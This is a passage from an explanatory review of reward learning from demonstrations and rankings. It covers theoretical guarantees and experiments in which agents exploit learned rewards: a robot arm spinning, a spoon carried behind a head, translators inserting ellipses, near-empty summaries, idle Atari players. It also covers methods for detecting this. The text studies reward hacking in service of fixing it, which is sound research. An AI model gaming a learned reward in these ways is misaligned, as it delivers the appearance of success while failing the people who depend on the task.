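Suppose the true reward lies between 0 and 1 at each step and γ is 0.99. The best policy has a return of 90, the demonstrations average 60, and ε_Φ is 5. If the largest error is 0.1, the right side is 5 + 20 = 25, which is below the demonstrations' shortfall of 30. The guarantee therefore holds, and the agent's return is at least 65. If the largest error is 0.2, the right side is 5 + 40 = 45 and the guarantee fails. The agent's return could then be as low as 45, although it might still surpass the demonstrator, because the condition is sufficient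 but not necessary.

Multiplying both sides by 1 − γ turns the returns into averages per step. The demonstrator in this example earns 0.3 less per step than the best policy. Apart from a small allowance for ε_Φ, the largest error in the learned reward must be less than half of that gap. If the gap were only 0.02, the learned reward would have to be accurate to within 0.01 in every state. A weaker demonstrator therefore makes the condition easier to meet if the learned reward is equally accurate, but it may be less accurate because weak recordings contain little evidence about good behaviour.

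The guarantee is only for beating the average demonstration. But the limit on the agent's loss does not depend on the demonstrator, so the same proof works for the best demonstration if its return replaces the average. If the best demonstration in the example scored 70, the shortfall would be 20, and even an error of 0.1 would be too large for the guarantee to hold.

### One wrong state is enough

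If the agent's policy is exactly optimal for the learned reward, ε_Φ drops out. The term w · [Φ(best) − Φ(agent)] is the predicted return of the truly best policy minus that of the agent. No policy has a higher predicted return than the agent's, so this term cannot be positive, and the condition becomes

J(best) − J(demo) > 2‖ε‖∞ / (1 − γ)

With perfect training, the guarantee depends only on the largest error over all states, including those that no demonstration visited. In the example, the guarantee holds if that error is below 0.15.

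Suppose that the learned reward is exactly right everywhere except in one state that the demonstrations never visit, where it is 1 and the true reward is 0. It fits the demonstrations perfectly, so checking it against them can't reveal the error. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that enters this state at once and stays there has a predicted return of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. The best policy under the true reward has a predicted return of only 90, so the agent chooses the unvisited state. Its true return is 0, compared with the demonstrator's 60.

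The largest error is a crude measure of danger. If the learned reward in the unvisited state were 0.5, staying there would have a predicted return of only 50, and the agent would have no reason to stay. But the right side of the condition would still be 100, so the theorem would give no guarantee.

An error of 0.5 in every state would also break the condition, even though it shifts every policy's return by the same 50 points and doesn't change how the policies rank. An intermediate line of the proof avoids this problem by using the difference between the highest and lowest errors, which is zero when the error is constant.

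### How rankings narrow the set of possible rewards

Demonstrations and comparisons usually fit many reward functions. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) points out that this can remain true even with unlimited data. The ambiguity is harmless if all the remaining reward functions lead to the same policy. For example, adding γh(next state) − h(current state) to the reward, where h is any function of the state, doesn't change the best policy, because over a whole trajectory the additions cancel except for a term that depends only on the starting state. The walker's two possible rewards, for distance and for survival, are a harmful case because they lead to different behaviour.

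Even flawless demonstrations can leave much about the reward ambiguous. Brown and colleagues give an example with three actions, in which the expert always picks the best one. A reward of 1 for that action and 0 for the other two fits the expert's choices perfectly, even if one of those two is far worse than the other. If the environment changed and the best action no longer worked, the agent would have no basis for choosing between the other two unless it had also learned from a ranking of all three outcomes.

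Rankings help because each comparison rules out some of the possible weights. If trajectory B is better than trajectory A, the true weights must satisfy

w · [Φ(B) − Φ(A)] > 0

With two features, the possible weights can be drawn as a disc. A comparison between two policies cuts the disc along a line through its centre and rules out one half. An optimal demonstration amounts to a set of comparisons in which the best policy ranks above every other policy. A complete ranking adds comparisons among the other policies, so it leaves either the same set of weights or a smaller one.

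Brown and colleagues calculate that every random comparison halves the set of wrong weights that remain, so k comparisons leave a share of 1/2ᵏ. Removing a share x takes

k = log₂(1 / (1 − x))

comparisons. Seven leave 1/128, or 0.8%, and therefore remove about 99%.

"Random" here means drawn evenly from all correct comparisons between all possible trajectories, which Brown and colleagues acknowledge is infeasible. Their calculation also assumes that each new comparison rules out half of the remaining wrong weights. This is optimistic, because the remaining weights tend to be close to the true ones and give the same result on most further comparisons. Each comparison makes a cut through the space of possible weights. With two features and cuts that are equally likely in every direction, the average share of wrong weights left after k comparisons is 1/(k + 1), so seven comparisons leave 12.5%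 and 99 leave 1%. Halving is more realistic when there are many more features than comparisons, because each random cut is then nearly perpendicular to the earlier ones.

Similar demonstrations give much less information than random ones, because the direction of each cut depends on how the two trajectories differ. In the walker example, demonstration B exceeds A by 1 metre and 10 steps, C exceeds B by the same amounts, and C exceeds A by twice as much. All three comparisons therefore cut along the same line, so the first removes half of the possible weights and the other two remove none. More recordings at the same walking pace would not help. Adding a recording of the walker standing still for 40 steps, ranked last, would cut in a different direction and leave only about 2% of the possible weights, though the exact figure depends on the units for distance and time.

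Missing comparisons can mislead an agent even when all the comparisons it has are correct. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* gives an example with three actions, which have true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. A good demonstrator always takes the first action, two mediocre ones nearly always take the second, and a bad one always takes the third. The data contain only three comparisons, which rank the good demonstrator and each mediocre one above the bad one.

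The learner has one point of reward to divide among the actions. Two of the three comparisons favour the second action, so the best fit gives it the whole point. The trained agent then always takes the second action and earns nothing, although the data included a perfect demonstrator. Adding the two missing comparisons, between that demonstrator and the mediocre ones, would move the whole point to the first action. T-REX drew its pairs from a complete ranking, so the example shows a risk of incomplete comparisons more than a flaw in T-REX.

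### A guarantee that does not need accuracy everywhere

Pessimism can remove the need for a reward that is accurate in every state. In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) keep all the reward weights that fit the comparisons within statistical error. They score each policy by its lowest predicted return under any of these weights and choose the policy with the highest score.

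Their guarantee compares the agent with any other policy π:

J(agent) ≥ J(π) − error(π)

The error is small if the comparisons cover the features of π well, and it shrinks as the number of comparisons grows. An agent is therefore certain to surpass its demonstrator if the data cover some policy that beats the demonstrator by more than this error, even if the learned reward is badly wrong about everything else.

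That policy does not have to appear in the recordings. The three walker demonstrations fit any reward function in which a metre and ten steps are together worth 1 point, including odd ones that penalise distance. The table applies the worst-case rule to three of these reward functions.

| Behaviour | 1 per metre | 0.1 per step | 0.15 per step, −0.5 per metre | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration C | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
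| Walking at the old pace for 100 steps | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Jogging to the end | 20 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Sprinting, then falling | 40 | 8 | −8 | −8 |
| Standing still | 0 | 10 | 15 | 0 |

A pessimistic agent walks at the demonstrator's pace but for much longer. It covers 10 metres, more than three times as far as the best demonstration, and it avoids the exploit of standing still. It also gives up jogging and sprinting, which would have taken it further, because no recording showed whether moving faster was good.

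Without pessimism, more comparisons may not help. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with only four actions in which an agent that maximises the best-fitting reward falls at least 0.1 short of the best action on average, however many comparisons there are. The pessimistic agent's shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons.

These results assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the judges follow the Bradley-Terry model. Zhu and colleagues note that their method may not work directly when the reward is a neural network. They suggest instead keeping the policy close to its starting point, as the KL penalty does, although that penalty did not raise the peak in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

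### Knowing which features are good

More than a decade before D-REX, Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, proved a guarantee that requires no rankings. The learner needs to know only the sign of each feature, meaning whether more of it is good or bad. An earlier method had matched the demonstrator's feature totals, which ensured that the agent did almost as well as the demonstrator but kept it from doing much better.

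Syed and Schapire treat learning as a game. The learner picks a policy, and an imaginary opponent picks the weights that make this policy look worst compared with the demonstrator. The opponent has to respect the signs, so once every feature points in the good direction, no weight can be negative. If v is the learner's advantage when both play as well as possible, the result is

J(agent) ≥ J(demonstrator) + v − error

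The error shrinks with more demonstrations and more computation. v is never negative, because the learner could always match the demonstrator. It is positive if some policy beats the demonstrator on every feature, since that policy is better whatever the weights are. For the walker, it would be enough to know that neither distance nor survival is bad. This rules out the reward function that penalises distance, and jogging to the end beats all three demonstrations on both features.

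If the signs of the feature weights are unknown, the learner has to include each feature together with its negative. Any gain on one is then a loss on the other, and the opponent can put all the weight on the loss. The advantage v falls to zero, and the agent just mimics the demonstrator.

Syed and Schapire tested their method in a simple driving simulator. They specified for the agent that speed was good and that collisions and leaving the road were bad. One demonstrator drove fast and ignored other cars, colliding 1.1 times per second. The agent that learned from it drove just as fast but collided 0.5 times per second. Another demonstrator drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road. The agent that learned from it drove at medium speed and did neither.

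An agent with no demonstrations also drove at medium speed without collisions or leaving the road. The bad demonstrator therefore had no visible effect on the result, and the improvement came from knowing the signs of the reward weights. The fast demonstrator did have an effect, because the agent had to allow for the possibility that only speed mattered to be sure of doing at least as well as that driver. It therefore drove fast and accepted some collisions.

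## Which flaws led to exploitation in controlled experiments?

In theory, a learned reward that is too high in a single state is enough to ruin an agent. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied how such errors arise in practice. They first trained a reward model on nearly ideal data, and agents still exploited the model. Then they varied one flaw at a time.

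### Accurate reward models, useless robots

The main experiments used three simulated robot tasks. In Reacher, an arm with two joints has to move its fingertip to a target. In Feeding, a robot brings a spoonful of food to a person's mouth, and in Itch Scratching it scratches a spot on the person's arm.

Tien and colleagues fully trained an agent on the true reward and used it as the demonstrator. They recorded it at six noise levels, replacing between 0% and 100% of its actions with random ones. The largest dataset had 324 recordings, which form 52,326 pairs. In each pair, the recording with the higher true return counted as better. T-REX and D-REX started from weak demonstrators, but these recordings included expert behaviour. An agent trained on the learned reward therefore had little room to surpass the demonstrator, and the reward only had to lead it back to behaviour already in the data.

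A new agent then trained on the frozen reward model for a million steps. Where the table gives two numbers, the first is for this agent and the second is for an agent trained on the true reward. Test accuracy is the share of 1,770 new pairs that the reward model ranked correctly.

| Task | Test accuracy | Learned return | True return | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 45.0 / 3.4 | −42.7 / −5.6 | 10% / 83% |
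| Feeding | 97.6% | 277.2 / 124.0 | −27.4 / 128.9 | 60% / 99% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 16.6 / 10.3 | −47.2 / 248.4 | 1% / 97% |

In every task, the agent trained on the learned reward had the higher learned return but a much lower true return. The agent did maximise the learned reward, so these are cases of exploitation rather than failed training.

### From a slight correlation to a spinning arm

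In Reacher, the true reward depends only on the fingertip's distance from the target and on how much torque the joints use. The reward model also received the joints' angles and speeds. In the recordings, high joint speed happened to go with slightly higher reward, so the model learned to reward speed a little. The trained agent folded its arm and spun as fast as it could.

A small error in the learned reward can have a large effect. Suppose, as an invented example, that the reward subtracts the distance to the target, which is never more than 1, and adds 0.02 times the joint speed. If the recorded speeds lie between 0 and 5, speed adds at most 0.1 per step, and the reward still ranks most pairs correctly. But an agent that spins at a speed of 100 gains 2 points per step from speed, while missing the target loses it at most 1.

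The reward model correctly ranked a recording of a folded arm below one of a successful reach. It made its mistake only when the folded arm also spun very fast, which the recordings did not show.

The error in Feeding involved a relevant input. Nearly all the recordings showed the spoon in front of the person's face. Let d be the spoon's distance in front of the mouth, with negative values behind it. The correct reward for position is −|d|, but −d fits those recordings equally well because the two are equal whenever d is positive. If the spoon is 20 centimetres behind the mouth, the correct formula gives −20 and the wrong one gives +20. The robot therefore learned to carry the spoon towards the mouth, past it and behind the person's head.

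Tien and colleagues also measured how far training moved the agents from the reward model's training data, using a KL divergence between the states and actions in that data and those the agents produced. Most of the flaws they studied increased this divergence.

They also compared learned rewards with the true one using EPIC, a distance measure that is zero when two reward functions are equivalent. Its result depends on the behaviour used for the comparison. A large reward model was closer to the true reward than a small one on the original recordings (0.210 against 0.233), but further from it on the behaviour that agents produced in training (0.707 against 0.598).

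### Varying one flaw at a time

Removing irrelevant inputs helped greatly in Reacher. Performance fell almost in proportion to the number of irrelevant inputs Tien and colleagues left in. In Feeding, removing them did not help, because the main error came from the spoon's position, an input the reward model needed.

Noisy labels also led to much worse agents. One simulated judge chose at random using Bradley-Terry probabilities, so it made most of its mistakes on pairs with similar returns. Less than 3% of its labels were wrong. The resulting reward model was at least as accurate on test data as one trained on perfect labels, yet its agent performed far worse. Collecting more comparisons from this judge appeared to make the agent even worse, although the error rate stayed about the same. Noise and irrelevant inputs together did more damage than either alone.

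To test the effect of missing information, Tien and colleagues hid the food from the reward model in Feeding. The robot learned to bring the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. Its true return was −120.8 and it succeeded 4% of the time, compared with 126.1 and 97% when the reward model could observe the food. The KL divergence from the training data rose from 4.7 to 45.7. An agent trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without observing the food, so the missing information was necessary for the reward model but not for the policy.

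The fully informed agent in this comparison did much better than the one in the main Feeding experiment, whose true return was −27.4. The paper does not explain the difference, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

In Itch Scratching, a proper scratch requires the tool to touch the right spot, move a minimum distance from the previous point of contact and not press too hard. The reward model received all the measurements needed to check these conditions but failed to combine them. Performance improved greatly when Tien and colleagues added a single input that indicated whether a scratch had occurred.

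More data did not reliably solve the problem. The next table shows the true returns of agents whose reward models learned from datasets of three sizes. It includes two more tasks, HalfCheetah and Lunar Lander (in which a spacecraft has to land gently).

| Task | 780 comparisons | 7,140 comparisons | 52,326 comparisons | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | −13.3 | −11.9 | −42.7 | −5.6 |
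| Feeding | −153.0 | −45.4 | −27.4 | 128.9 |
| Itch Scratching | −56.6 | −68.0 | −47.2 | 248.4 |
| Lunar Lander | −5,496 | −6,272 | −747 | 179 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,627 | 2,968 | 1,237 | 3,447 |

HalfCheetah is the exception. With 780 comparisons, the agent exploited the learned reward. With 52,326, the agent's return under the learned reward was only 191, while an agent trained on the true reward got 816 under the same learned reward. So the reward model ranked the two agents correctly, and the first agent failed to maximise the learned reward. HalfCheetah's true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, which the reward model received as an input. This may also help explain why T-REX worked so well on that robot.

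Tien and colleagues tried two remedies, and both failed. First, they subtracted a penalty for leaving the training data, calculated with a classifier trained to distinguish the agent's behaviour from the recordings. The classifier stayed fixed during training, and the agent learned to exploit it too. They also tried online feedback, adding comparisons of ten new trajectories in each of 50 rounds, but performance remained poor. They call this test preliminary, but it suggests that the success of online feedback in Atari games may not carry over to other tasks.

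### Calm water and yellow keys

Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, built six small grid worlds with misleading clues. In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water to a goal. The water ripples while the agent moves and calms when it stops. In recordings where the agent walks straight to the goal and stops there, calm water predicts success, so a reward model may learn to reward calm water. An agent can then earn this reward by standing still anywhere.

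In the other three worlds, the goal had its usual position or colour in 90% of the training episodes. For example, most of the keys the agent had to fetch were yellow. In the tests, the goal could have any position or colour.

Chen and colleagues limited recordings of poor performance to a tenth of the data, reasoning that people rarely let serious failures happen in practice. This also removed many of the examples that could have shown that a clue was misleading.

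Their remedy, IMPEC, selects the recording whose rank would give the reward model the most information. It then asks the judge to compare this recording with ones already ranked until it finds the right place. Each placement implies many other comparisons that the judge doesn't have to make, because a recording that beats the fifth-best also beats everything ranked below it.

The table gives average true returns over five training runs. The standard method used randomly chosen pairs and the same total number of questions.

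| Task | Misleading clue | Standard method | IMPEC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty room | Calm water | 12.9 | 18.1 |
| Random obstacles | Calm water | 7.2 | 11.8 |
| Lava | Calm water | 8.7 | 17.7 |
| Lava with changing goal | Usual position | 3.5 | 7.2 |
| Fetch a key | Usual colour | 10.6 | 11.5 |
| Go to a door | Usual position | 1.6 | 1.7 |

IMPEC averaged more in all six worlds, but the difference was clearly larger than chance would explain only in lava with a changing goal (p = 0.01). Most of its advantage came from failing less often. In a separate test with 25 runs of each method, the standard method failed six times and IMPEC twice, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.08).

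In the lava world, more data also helped the standard method. It still failed in some runs with 900 comparisons and became as consistent as IMPEC at 1,500. Chen and colleagues describe this as ten times IMPEC's data, but they count only the 150 pairs it started with. IMPEC needed 300 including the questions it used for sorting, so the ratio is five. IMPEC may also be sensitive to mistakes by the judge, because one wrong answer can put a recording in the wrong place and produce many false comparisons. The experiments used fairly little noise.

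### Sudoku grids and endless sentences

In *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation*, Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022) separated three flaws by training small language models to complete Sudoku grids. A program can check whether a grid is valid, so the true reward was known. The learned reward was a classifier's estimate of the probability that the grid was valid.

To test label noise, Pang and colleagues gave the classifier a million examples, including 500 invalid grids labelled as valid. Those 500 were the only examples that ended in 7. To test a natural correlation, they used correctly labelled grids in which nearly every invalid grid repeated a number in its last nine cells. Valid grids never do this, but a grid without such a repeat can still be invalid. To test a shift in the data, they used only examples that ended in 1, so the classifier had no evidence about grids with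 other endings.

| Flaw | Classifier's test accuracy | Average learned reward during training | Valid grids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label noise | 99.3% | Above 0.8 | Under 15% |
| Natural correlation | 99.9% | 0.96 | 7% |
| Shift in the data | 96.5% | Above 0.8 | Under 10% |

In the experiment with label noise, 500 examples, only 0.05% of the data, were wrongly labelled as valid. They did little harm to a model that simply imitated all the examples labelled as valid, which completed 74.7% of grids correctly. But when another model started searching for high reward, about 85% of its grids soon ended in 7.

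The same flaws appeared in translation and summarisation. In one experiment, experts had marked errors in Chinese-to-English translations, and the reward model learned to predict which words were free of errors. Experts had marked 98.3% of ellipses as correct, so the policy learned to put an ellipsis in more than three-quarters of its translations. In another run, the policy overused the word "conduct", writing "the many persons have been able to conduct attention" where the reference translation meant that people had become interested.

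When a summariser was trained to avoid false statements, more than 90% of its summaries were at most two tokens long. The shortest summary in the reward model's data had seven tokens, so the data contained no evidence that a nearly empty summary was bad.

BLEURT, a learned measure of translation quality, had the same problem with repetition. One long translation degenerated into phrases such as "and then, 'and then, you know,' and then", and 39.7% of its three-token sequences repeated earlier ones. Pang and colleagues don't report its BLEURT score, but among translations of long passages, those with more than 40% repetition averaged 42.7 and those with less than 20% averaged 42.3. Repetition therefore didn't lower the policy's score, and its long translations became more repetitive as training went on. Only 0.02% of the translations in BLEURT's training data were that repetitive.

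### What the demonstrator did not attend to

Demonstrations can also leave unclear what matters in a task. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) give the example of someone guiding a robot arm that carries a cup of coffee. The person always keeps the cup upright but passes a laptop at varying distances. The distance may not matter, or the person may have been too busy with the cup to control the distance. Standard methods assume that it doesn't matter, so the robot may later carry coffee over the laptop.

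Their method looks for features that vary unusually widely between demonstrations. A language model first removes features that people are unlikely to care about, such as the distance to an apple. The robot then names the uncertain feature and asks for new demonstrations that focus on it. The program fits the reward using the new demonstrations for that feature and the original ones for the other features.

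In simulation, this usually recovered the true reward faster than asking about random features. Merker and colleagues then tested the questions with 12 people and a physical robot arm. They measured the true reward of the 20 trajectories that the learned reward ranked highest, on a scale where 1 is the full range of true reward across the possible trajectories in the test set. Demonstrations after a targeted question improved this score by 0.021. The score fell by 0.018 when the robot only asked for more demonstrations, and by 0.016 when it first showed what it had learned.

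The effects are small, and the question itself may not have caused most of the gain. Without the special weighting of old and new demonstrations, the score after a targeted question fell by 0.017. When all three conditions used the weighting, the differences between them were no longer statistically significant. The question was also ambiguous. When the robot asked about the laptop, some people demonstrated a safe working distance and others moved as far away as possible.

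A follow-up, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), replaced the extra demonstrations with comparisons. The program discards what it had inferred about the neglected features, assumes irrelevant ones have almost no weight, and keeps its estimates for the others. It then chooses pairs of trajectories that differ mainly in the neglected features. In simulation, this method scored 13% higher than standard question selection after five comparisons, and 30.8% higher in the best case.

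In a second study with 12 people, this method and an explanation of what to focus on each improved the result, and they worked best together. But in simulations with one neglected feature, the explanations eventually made the result worse. If people judge clips only by the distance to the laptop, their answers cannot show how much that distance matters compared with keeping the cup upright.

In both studies with people, the experimenters told the program which feature the demonstrations had neglected, so the studies did not test whether the robot could identify that feature itself. Both studies also used the learned reward only to choose among existing trajectories. An agent trained on the reward could have found much stranger behaviour, like the spinning arm.

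### Which flaws recur and which depend on the task

All of these studies involved gaps in the training data. The reward models were trained on few or no examples of a fast-spinning arm, a spoon behind someone's head, an agent standing still away from its goal or a two-word summary. Even large datasets left such gaps if the new recordings resembled the old ones. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, found a similar problem in three leading reward models for robots, which were trained mostly on successful behaviour. The models gave too much reward to unsafe actions, poor execution and shortcuts that only appeared to complete the task. Adding even a modest amount of real bad behaviour to the training data reduced these errors.

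Misleading correlations are nearly as common, and the remedy depends on the task. Deleting an input works when the true reward does not depend on it, as with joint speed in Reacher. It cannot work for the spoon's position, or for the calm water if the same inputs also describe something important. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) instead has judges give a short reason with each choice. If every large box in the data is red, the reward model can learn from "because it picks up the large box" that size matters and colour does not. When the colours changed, reward models trained this way were up to 1.5 times as accurate as those trained with other methods.

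The effect of label noise varies most. T-REX tolerated errors in up to about 15% of pairs on the Hopper robot. In Tien and colleagues' experiments, errors in under 3% of labels badly hurt an agent, and in Sudoku 0.05% was enough. The error rate alone is a poor guide to the harm. The Sudoku errors were especially harmful because they all shared a feature that the policy could easily reproduce.

Missing information caused severe problems in Feeding, but only one of these experiments tested it directly. This flaw is also the hardest to correct with more comparisons, because a reward model that receives no information about the food cannot learn to reward keeping it on the spoon.

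Current reward models for language still have several of these flaws. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models and found errors related to length, flattery and expressed confidence in all of them. Some newer models had overcorrected for length and penalised a correct answer to a mathematics problem for being wordy. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) warns that correcting one bias can shift optimisation to another that correlates with it. When length is corrected, the most likely substitutes are flattery and expressed confidence.

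## Can exploitation be detected without the true reward?

Without the true return, someone training an agent can check only the predicted return, which rises whether the agent is improving or exploiting the learned reward. But many reward functions usually fit the same rankings, and an agent that does well under only some of them may be exploiting them.

### Sampling many rewards instead of one

Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, built this idea into a version of T-REX called Bayesian REX. It works as follows:

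1. A neural network learns to summarise each screen as 64 numbers, its features φ(s). It trains on the T-REX ranking loss and on other tasks, such as predicting which button the player pressed. After that, the network stays fixed.
2. The reward is the weighted sum w · φ(s), as in the D-REX theorem. The program starts with random weights, changes them slightly and uses the Bradley-Terry formula to calculate how well the new weights explain the 66 comparisons among 12 demonstrations. It always accepts weights that explain them better and sometimes accepts weights that explain them worse. Repeating this 200,000 times gives a large sample of reward functions, in which those that fit well appear most often.
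3. The policy under examination plays 100 games, and the program averages its feature totals, Φ(π). The policy's predicted return under any sampled reward is then w · Φ(π).

Generating 100,000 samples takes about five minutes on a laptop. Older Bayesian methods require training an agent for every candidate reward, which takes more than ten hours per sample in Atari.

Brown and colleagues report each policy's average predicted return over the sampled rewards and a pessimistic value that the predicted return exceeds under 95% of those rewards. The pessimistic value is a softer version of Zhu and colleagues' worst-case rule, applied to a finished policy instead of during training.

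### The idle player in Beam Rider

The learned rewards seemed to favour long games, so Brown and colleagues tested a policy that never presses a button. In Beam Rider, it survives until the emulator stops the game after 99,994 steps. They compared this no-action policy with four others, A to D, saved at successive stages of training on the true score.

| Policy | Average predicted return | Pessimistic value | Game score | Steps |
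|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 17.1 | 7.9 | 481 | 1,373 |
| B | 22.7 | 11.9 | 703 | 1,413 |
| C | 45.5 | 24.9 | 1,829 | 2,390 |
| D | 57.6 | 31.5 | 2,587 | 2,965 |
| Idle | 102.5 | −1,557.1 | 0 | 99,994 |

The idle policy scored far higher on average under the sampled rewards than the best ordinary policy, but its pessimistic value revealed the exploitation. The idle policy's average reward per step was only about 0.001, compared with 0.019 for policy D. Evidently, an idle step had a slightly positive reward under some samples and a slightly negative one under others, and this tiny difference became enormous over 100,000 steps.

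The researchers made up the idle policy as an exploit, but they also tested one that an agent had discovered. That agent, trained with an earlier version of the method, had learned to move rapidly left and right, which kept its ship between two of the enemies' firing lanes. Over 2,000 steps it scored 2.2 points, and both of its values were lower than those of an agent trained on the true score.

In the same test, Bayesian REX detected an exploit of an older reward but overrated the agent trained on its own reward. That agent, trained with the finished version of the method, had a pessimistic value of 38.1, against 19.5 for the agent trained on the true score, although it scored only 649 points and the other scored 2,135.

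### Why novelty is not enough

Breakout was harder. The idle player never releases the ball, so the wall stays intact. Brown and colleagues also included an agent trained on the most probable of the sampled rewards. It scored 401 points after learning from demonstrations that reached at most 32. They then ranked one game by this agent above all the demonstrations and one idle game below them, and sampled the rewards again.

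| Policy | Game score | Average, before | Pessimistic, before | Average, after | Pessimistic, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.9 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| B | 15.8 | 6.3 | 3.7 | 8.7 | 5.5 |
| C | 27.7 | 10.6 | 5.8 | 18.3 | 12.1 |
| D | 41.2 | 13.9 | 6.2 | 26.3 | 17.1 |
| Trained agent | 401.0 | 98.2 | −370.2 | 606.8 | 289.1 |
| Idle | 0.0 | 41.2 | 1.0 | −5.0 | −13.5 |

Before the extra rankings, the pessimistic value placed the best player last, far below the idle player. Anyone using it to decide which agent to keep would have discarded the one that surpassed its demonstrator. Brown and colleagues suggest that this happened because none of the demonstrations included hits on the top layers of bricks, so the rankings did not rule out that only the lower layers should be hit.

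The mathematics explains why this can happen. If the sampled returns are roughly normally distributed, the pessimistic value is approximately

w̄ · Φ(π) − 1.64 √(Φ(π)ᵀ Σ Φ(π))

where w̄ is the average of the sampled weights and Σ is their covariance, a measure of how they vary together. The second term is large when a policy does a lot of something that the rankings say little about. It is equally large whether that behaviour is brilliant or useless. Novelty alone therefore cannot distinguish improvement from exploitation, and in Breakout one further judgement about each policy supplied the missing information.

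In Seaquest, the sampled rewards consistently overvalued the idle policy. It had an average of 2,471.6 and a pessimistic value of 842.5, while no ordinary policy averaged more than 56.0. Ranking a single 3,000-step idle clip corrected this, lowering the idle policy's average to −321.7. The "95%" is a share of the sampled rewards, not the probability that the estimate is right. Brown and colleagues note that their bounds depend on good features and accurate rankings.

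The pessimistic value correctly ranked the idle policy last in three of the five games: Beam Rider, Enduro and Space Invaders. The average had already ranked it last in Enduro and Space Invaders, so pessimism corrected the idle policy's rank only in Beam Rider.

Part of the problem was the length of the games. In Space Invaders, a person who hid behind a barrier without shooting received higher values than one who shot down two columns of aliens, because the hiding player's game lasted longer. When the researchers compared only the first 600 steps of each recording, the order was right. This check takes almost no work and doesn't need the true reward.

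Two other ways of measuring uncertainty also failed in some games. An ensemble of five T-REX reward models detected the idle policy in Seaquest, but in Beam Rider its pessimistic values ranked policy D below policy A. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a single network, gave the idle policy the highest pessimistic value in both Breakout and Seaquest.

Ranking a suspicious trajectory takes little effort, but someone must first notice that it is suspicious. Brown and colleagues also used the corrected rewards only to re-rate existing policies, so they did not test whether a new agent would find another exploit. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) tested this with language models trained for clinical counselling and creative writing. Retraining the reward model on discovered exploits did not prevent reward hacking.

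### Training a fresh agent on the finished reward

Another test, which Ibarz and colleagues used in Atari, is to train a new agent from scratch on the finished, frozen reward model. The new agent may reach states that the original agent never visited and that the reward model overrates. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) studies when such retraining fails.

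Their main experiment used the HalfCheetah robot. The reward model learned from 2,000 synthetic comparisons, collected in 50 rounds while the original agent trained. The researchers varied only how long that agent trained, from 1 million to 8 million steps. At each setting, they repeated the process ten times and trained five fresh agents on each finished reward model.

Longer training made the original agents better and the fresh agents worse. McKinney and colleagues suggest that the comparisons caused this. With 8 million steps, the original agent trained for 160,000 steps between rounds, so it was soon running well in most of the clips. The reward model learned little about the clumsy movements that every new agent starts with. The Pong agents of Christiano and colleagues had the opposite problem, because their reward model had learned only from early, clumsy play.

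A second experiment used a grid with two rooms, where the agent was supposed to stay in the inner room. The original agents rarely visited the outer room, so the comparisons contained little information about it, and some reward models assigned high rewards there by accident. With a single reward network, some fresh policies did much better than the originals, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. With the average of five networks, every fresh policy did at least as well as its original. The original agents performed about equally well in both cases, so watching them would not have revealed the difference.

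The effect of longer training did not appear everywhere. In a smaller grid with a single goal, longer training increased the EPIC distance between the learned reward and the true one but did not noticeably harm the fresh policies.

McKinney and colleagues used the true return to decide which retraining runs had failed. Without it, a person would have to watch the original and retrained agents, which works only if the failure is visible. Retraining still turns a hidden error in the reward model into behaviour that someone can watch. But because retraining tests the reward model, a failure does not mean that the original agent was exploiting the learned reward.

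### Inspecting the reward model

Finding the errors in the reward model before training any agent would save compute. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) tried this in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* using saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that most affect the predicted reward. They then tested their guesses on images they had altered by hand.

Michaud and colleagues trained their reward models directly on the true reward at each step, which is easier than learning from comparisons. In one grid world, the agent earned 1 point for reaching a goal block, and it hid the block from view when it got there. A saliency map suggested that the reward model had instead learned to give 1 point whenever no goal was visible. Michaud and colleagues confirmed this by deleting the goal from the image, which raised the predicted reward to about 1 even though the agent had not reached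 the goal.

This flaw did no harm in the tests, but it would matter in a world where the agent could destroy the goals. In a test world with two goals, the predicted reward was close to 0 for reaching a goal and slightly negative otherwise. Reaching a goal was therefore still the best thing to do, and agents trained on the predicted reward did almost exactly as well as agents trained on the true reward.

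The Atari results were misleading too. In Seaquest, the most important part of the screen was the score display, which the researchers had left visible. In Breakout, the most important part was the ball, which seems much more sensible. Breakout updates its displayed score one step too late to be useful. The table shows the scores of agents trained on each reward.

| Game | Score display | True reward | Learned reward | Learned as share of true |
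|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | Visible | 360.3 | 141.9 | 39% |
| Breakout | Removed | 258.5 | 90.1 | 35% |
| Seaquest | Visible | 1,746 | 712 | 41% |
| Seaquest | Removed | 934 | 540 | 58% |

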